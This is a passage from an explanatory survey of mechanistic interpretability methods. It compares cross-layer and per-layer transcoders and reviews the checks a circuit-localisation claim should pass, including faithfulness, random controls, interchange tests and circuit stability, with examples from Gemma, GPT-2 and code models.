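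These accounts lead to different predictions about unfamiliar text, so the researchers tested the PLT's verb-list features outside the licence. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them negatively at a modest strength changed the model's answer on the MIT License from "sell" to "selling". On a licence the researchers had made up, the same steering shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

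This is good evidence that Gemma has a general representation of verb form and that this representation can influence the memorised answer. If so, the CLT graph leaves out something relevant. The evidence for the rest of the PLT account is weaker, because changing the ending of "sell" doesn't show how the model retrieved the word.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right. Gemma may recite the licence through a shallow lookup, in which case the PLT shows intermediate structure that Gemma doesn't have. PLTs can't serve as the ground truth, because ordinary transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Anthropic researchers showed this on their Transformer Circuits Thread with a one-layer task, computing the absolute value of a number. Two neurons can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but a transcoder trained to match the output can use a different mechanism.

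The licence may also be an unusually hard test. Lange told a reader that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, even though these should be the easiest for a lookup table, and that the team couldn't yet explain why.

### Does a missing step matter?

Another reader argued that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and Lange and colleagues were still working on more case studies.

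The same reader questioned whether the Boolean result matters, since a single layer can compute the function. Lange thinks a CLT is supposed to show *how* the original model solves the task, which a one-layer description can't do for a model that takes two steps.

A third objection was that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and that the researchers could check this by giving the toy network inputs other than 1 and −1. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, then in the original network e is 2 and the other three neurons in layer 0 are 0, so i is 1. The four one-step features described earlier, of the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), all give 0. This calculation uses a simplified version of the lookup table, not the trained CLT, but it shows how a description can match the network on all 16 combinations of 1 and −1 and still fail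 on other inputs.

Lange welcomed the test but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses the method taught in school can both give the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Interventions on their intermediate steps can distinguish them even though their outputs are always the same, just as erasing e does in the Boolean network.

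### The case for keeping CLTs

CLTs still have the advantages of shorter paths and generally better replacement scores. PLTs can also miss real steps, because one missing feature breaks a long chain.

But a high replacement score doesn't resolve Lange and colleagues' objection. The CLT for the Boolean network has no errors, so it would get a perfect score even though its circuit is wrong. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same budget. We can't tell from these scores whether it places features more accurately, and the evaluation didn't use interventions to test intermediate steps.

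Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged the trade-off when they introduced the method. In their PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. They write that if the features also reinforce each other this way in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful in this case.

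CLTs don't always flatten a computation. The Dallas graph in the previous section kept the intermediate "Texas" step, and interventions supported that step. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also found that, in 12-layer models, features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in early and late layers were more specific to one. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of language features in the final layers. These results show that a CLT can preserve important differences between layers, although they don't rule out missing steps elsewhere.

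A test on a circuit that researchers had already studied gave a more mixed result. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a year after 1711. Many of the most influential features were in later layers, including the feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18", which was in layer 8. Activity was also concentrated in the later layers, so the CLT had not moved the whole comparison to the start of the model.

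Some of the features nevertheless looked like entries in a lookup table. One affected the predicted year only when the starting year was 11, and another only when it was between 6 and 14. The neurons in the earlier study responded to a much wider range of years. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which could favour narrow ones. It suggests that combining several prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. The result still shows that a CLT can place features late in the model and describe the computation as a set of special cases.

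### Changing the penalty or the range

Lange and colleagues consider a new sparsity penalty the most promising fix in the near term. It would add up the separate lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring their joint length, so nine vectors of length 1 would count as 9 rather than 3. They had not trained a CLT this way, but Hansen tried it on Qwen3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested that an additional penalty on the decoder lengths might help.

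The tanh may explain why the change did so little. For the weakly active feature in the earlier table, adding up the lengths raises the penalty for writing to nine layers from 0.15 to 0.42, almost as much as for nine separate features. For the strongly active one, the penalty rises only from 0.91 to 1.00, far below the 4.16 for separate features. A new penalty might therefore need a per-layer term outside the tanh. Hansen's report was also informal and measured only the number of active features per layer, so it doesn't show whether the new CLTs recovered any missing steps.

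The researchers also suggest penalising large differences in activity between layers, but this could produce spurious features in layers that do little. Another option is to reward features whose activations match those of real neurons in the same layer, which would tie the CLT more closely to the model's internal states. Training directly for better graphs may be difficult. When Draye and colleagues optimised the replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy, and a higher score would not have ruled out shortcuts.

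A more direct restriction is a windowed CLT, whose features can write only to nearby layers. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report had listed such limits as an open question, mainly as a way to reduce the compute needed for training. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 combinations of reading and writing layers. A CLT whose features could write only to their own layer and the next four would need 390.

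Lange and colleagues expect a window to prevent the longest jumps, such as a layer 0 feature that writes the final answer, but they had not tested this. A window would also split up features that really persist through many layers, and it would not remove the incentive to merge steps inside it. The Boolean network's two layers are adjacent, so any window that includes the next layer would still allow the same lookup table.

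## What checks should a localisation claim pass?

Ordinary experimental settings, like the design of a transcoder, can affect which layers seem to perform a computation. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (October 2026) investigated whether a small group of attention heads and MLPs explains why code models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They ran the same pipeline in 55 settings, covering ten models, three alternative languages (Rust, C# and PHP), two sets of prompts and two limits on the number of components. Whether the preference for Python looked localised depended on the settings.

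### How two choices changed the verdict

The behaviour metric, Δ, is the total probability of tokens that begin code in the alternative language minus the total probability of tokens that begin Python code. The size of the preference is Δ on a prompt labelled with the alternative language minus Δ on a matching prompt labelled Python. Since Δ lies between −1 and 1, the size of the preference can be at most 2.

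They looked for a circuit by replacing each component's output with its average and ranking the components by how far Δ fell. They kept the top 12 or 40, patched their activations into the Python prompt, and searched for a smaller set that produced 90% of the resulting shift. They then compared this circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.

| Prompts and models | Component limit | Circuit beats random sets | Steering changes the most likely token |
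|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts, base models | 12 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Labelled prompts, base models | 40 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Labelled prompts, instruction-tuned models | 12 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Real programs, base models | 12 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Searching more candidates can help even if the final circuit is small. For PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a search of 12 candidates found nothing useful, but a search of 40 found four components that shifted Δ by 1.25. The initial ranking measured the effect of removing components, while patching measured recovery, so some of these four probably ranked too low.

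Counting six circuits also makes the preference look more localised than it is. Four of the six circuits shifted Δ by only 0.02 to 0.07, less than 5% of the measured preference. Another had a large effect but contained 39 of the 40 candidates. Only the PHP circuit combined a large effect with few components.

Changing the prompts had an even greater effect. The labelled prompts end just after a comment such as "# language: python", where the model almost has to write "def", and the average preference was about 1.6. The other prompts came from real programs and ended where the model was rarely about to write any of the listed tokens, so both totals were close to zero and the preference was about 0.01. Because there was so little preference to change, failing to find a circuit on these prompts is almost no evidence of where the preference comes from.

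Neither number measures the default bias towards Python. A model without that bias would score nearly 2 on the labelled prompts by obeying the labels. On ten instructions without a label, Δ still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, but its averages ranged only from −0.39 to 0.08.

### What each check rules out

Kumar and colleagues recommend plotting localisation results across a range of component limits instead of reporting a single result. Other checks test for other errors in a claim.

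| Check | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit can't reproduce the behaviour |
| Completeness | The model has other ways to produce the behaviour |
| Minimality | Some of the circuit's components are unnecessary |
| Random sets matched for size, layer and type | Any similar set would have the same effect |
| Replacement values from other prompts | The components supply a constant signal unrelated to the content |
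| Held-out prompts | The selection fits quirks of the original prompts |
| Correction for multiple tests | A success among many attempts is due to chance |
| Output coherence | The intervention only damages the model |
| Several component limits and metrics | The result depends on an arbitrary setting |

The first three checks come from Wang and colleagues' work on the John-and-Mary circuit. The OR gate from the first section illustrates them if we add a component R that does nothing. The circuit {P} is faithful but incomplete, because removing P breaks the circuit but not the full model. The circuit {P, Q, R} is complete but not minimal, because it includes R. {P, Q} passes all three tests, even though removing P alone from the full model has no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore count a component as necessary if removing it has an effect once *some* other set of components has been removed.

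Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt. Their independence test checks whether the model's performance is unrelated to the performance of what remains when the circuit is removed. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and compare the effect of removing an original edge with that of removing an added one.

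Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The John-and-Mary circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the John-and-Mary circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

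Despite these failures, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. The strict tests can also be harsh or misleading. A circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, which counts wins and ignores their size. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it would classify both P and Q in the example above as unnecessary. And a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't reveal a difference, so it could pass because there are too few data.

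If removing a circuit breaks a behaviour, that alone is weak evidence that the behaviour is localised in the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that after circuits found by several methods were removed, the rest of the model had uniformly low faithfulness, even though the circuits differed in quality. When a circuit and the rest of the model both have low faithfulness, this means only that neither reproduces the behaviour alone.

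Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness score can also select the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared equal-sized circuits from four discovery methods. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, and counted how often the circuit and the model gave the same answer on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answer less often. For both measurements, they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so the disagreement must come from the change in metric or test prompts. The replacement still seems to contribute, since restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 selected cases.

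### Choosing a fair control

Kumar and colleagues matched their random sets for size but not for layer or type of component. This matters for the only circuit that beat random sets at both limits, a single MLP in CodeLlama-7B. That model has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, so a component picked uniformly at random would be a head 97% of the time. Patching an MLP usually changes more than patching one head, which may partly explain the result. In the counting experiments, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their heads with random heads from the same layers.

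Another control is to scramble only the information that is supposed to matter. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, used importance scores from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict which components matter in one with 3 billion. On the easier science questions, the predictions scored 0.47 on MIB's CPR measure, compared with 0.25 for a random mapping. Scrambling the smaller model's scores still gave 0.40, so most of the improvement over the random mapping on this task didn't depend on knowing which of the smaller model's components were important.

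Even a good random control can fail to reveal that a component matters for an uninteresting reason. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions.

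However, replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Those values were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The neurons seem to supply a signal that the model needs for every question of this kind, without carrying information about the particular city. We would expect such a signal to work on new questions too, so good transfer doesn't always support a claim about what information neurons carry.

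Held-out prompts should include new templates as well as new names or numbers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one GPT-2 circuit, found on John-and-Mary prompts with two people, had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 when a third person was added. Because the circuit scored so low on the original prompts, this is a poor test of how well a good circuit transfers.

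### Luck and damaged output

If we run 15 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the 15 circuits is better than random, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues used for edges, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033. Kumar and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most 0.05r/15, and accepts the first r results. This aims to keep the expected share of false findings among accepted results below 5%.

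Neither correction accounts for analyses that researchers ran but did not report, or for the dependence between similar prompts. Kumar and colleagues built their 64 labelled prompt pairs from only four templates, so their tests may overstate the amount of evidence.

Checking the output matters because Δ can rise without the model switching languages. Steering CodeLlama-7B towards Rust at the highest strength raised Δ from −0.69 to 0.00 because the model no longer favoured either set of tokens. Steering towards C# raised Δ to 0.35 at one strength, but the most likely next token was still not C# syntax.

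Kumar and colleagues therefore also require the most likely token to come from the new language and unrelated tasks to remain unaffected. Strong steering of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B towards C# failed the last requirement because it added more than 120 pieces of C# syntax to control outputs that should have contained none.

### Testing an explanation with swaps

A circuit can pass all these checks even when researchers are wrong about what its components do. Causal abstraction, the idea behind distributed alignment search, sets a stricter standard. It requires that changing a variable in a proposed algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

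Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we claim that a group of neurons stores a + b for later layers to add to c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. We then replace the group's activations with those from the input (4, 5, 7), where a + b is 9. If our claim is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons instead store b + c, and later layers add a, it will be 1 + 12 = 13. If they store the complete sum, it will be 16. Without the replacement, the output would be the same under all three explanations, but this interchange test distinguishes them.

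The earlier swap of "Texas" features for "California" features was an informal test of this kind. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers observe the effect in the original model's answer, which makes the test partly independent of the transcoder used to form the explanation.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In our example, (0, 3, 8) also has a + b = 3, so copying its activations into the group should leave the output at 6. If the neurons stored the complete sum, the output would change to 11. A full test makes these replacements throughout the network, including in parts that should be irrelevant under the explanation, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

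Vague explanations can pass this test too easily. If we claim only that the neurons depend on a, b and c in some way, we can replace their activations only with activations from an identical input, so the output never changes.

Interchange tests have other limits. A researcher has to propose the algorithm first, and the results cover only the inputs tested. Searching for the matching activations can produce the misleading successes described earlier. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, add that interchange accuracy is a weaker requirement than full causal abstraction, which must also account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

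### Can several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for them to test every possible circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid logic-gate interpretations each. They also tested two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both passed the interchange tests perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

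XOR on two binary inputs has only four cases, so many different explanations can fit them. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had many more.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name on every John-and-Mary prompt tested. They conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the normal model, in addition to the backups that appear after damage.

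The results allow another interpretation, which is that the search may have assembled a working circuit that the model doesn't normally use in that form. Keeping all the edges outside the first circuit, and only those, gave an accuracy of 46.2%, about what guessing would give. Those edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289, so the second circuit must depend on some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or on switching off other parts of the model that would interfere with it.

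Yavuz tested whether different subsets of one group of neurons could have the same effect on a model's answers to two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", and patching only four of them was enough. Across three models, patching the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, tests of all 4,096 subsets found two with no neurons in common that could each produce this preference. However, part of the effect was general disruption, because values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer.

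Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits differed, but edges found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with copying tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

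The same methods did detect a difference in small models that used two separate rules, so they were not simply insensitive. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections during evaluation. Makou and colleagues also warn against this practice, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### How stable are circuits?

Even if there were a single correct circuit, researchers might not find it reliably from a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled their prompts and reran gradient-based circuit discovery. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one, and the average was 0.56. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples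 before calling a circuit stable.

Part of the variation is real, because an edge's exact effect differs from prompt to prompt, and the gradient estimates add noise. Some of the circuits were also poor. Those for the John-and-Mary task in the instruction-tuned Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. We can't infer from their instability how much variation there would be among better circuits.

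Better estimation can make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified gradient method did this with similar faithfulness. It also reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so combining templates can hide real differences. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with different random seeds, using a method that leaves out borderline components. But a stable circuit can still be wrong, since a method that always selected the same irrelevant components would have an overlap of 1.

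Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found high overlap between the top ten attention heads of two models when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap sharply. A fixed rule can make two models look similar because it favours the same positions in the list for both.

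### Models with known circuits

Researchers can test localisation methods on models whose circuits they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, and TracrBench provides a larger collection of such models. InterpBench trains more realistic transformers to contain known circuits. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out, these benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, which is different from explaining what those components do.

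Known circuits can also reveal faults in the tests. Geng and colleagues replaced parts of InterpBench circuits and compared the altered circuits with the originals. On one task, when they measured faithfulness with zero ablation, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons. These higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The error rate fell to 1.1% when they replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of zeros.

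Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume a single correct circuit. The assumption is reasonable for a model that researchers have built to contain one, but a method that succeeds on that model may not succeed on models with redundant mechanisms. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

### Useful without being unique

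An explanation used to predict or control a model may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same system differently but make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues likewise regard the circuits they found as meaningful and causally relevant, but not as *the* mechanism of the task.

How complete a localisation claim must be depends on its use. Someone who wants to correct an answer may need only one intervention that works reliably on new prompts. Completeness matters much more when removing a dangerous ability, because other components could still produce it.

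A developer who wants a code model to write Rust needs an intervention that works, even if it doesn't provide a unique explanation of why the model defaults to Python. Steering changed the most likely next token in only 9 of the 45 settings with labelled prompts, and it often had to be strong enough to damage the output. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider prompting and fine-tuning more dependable.
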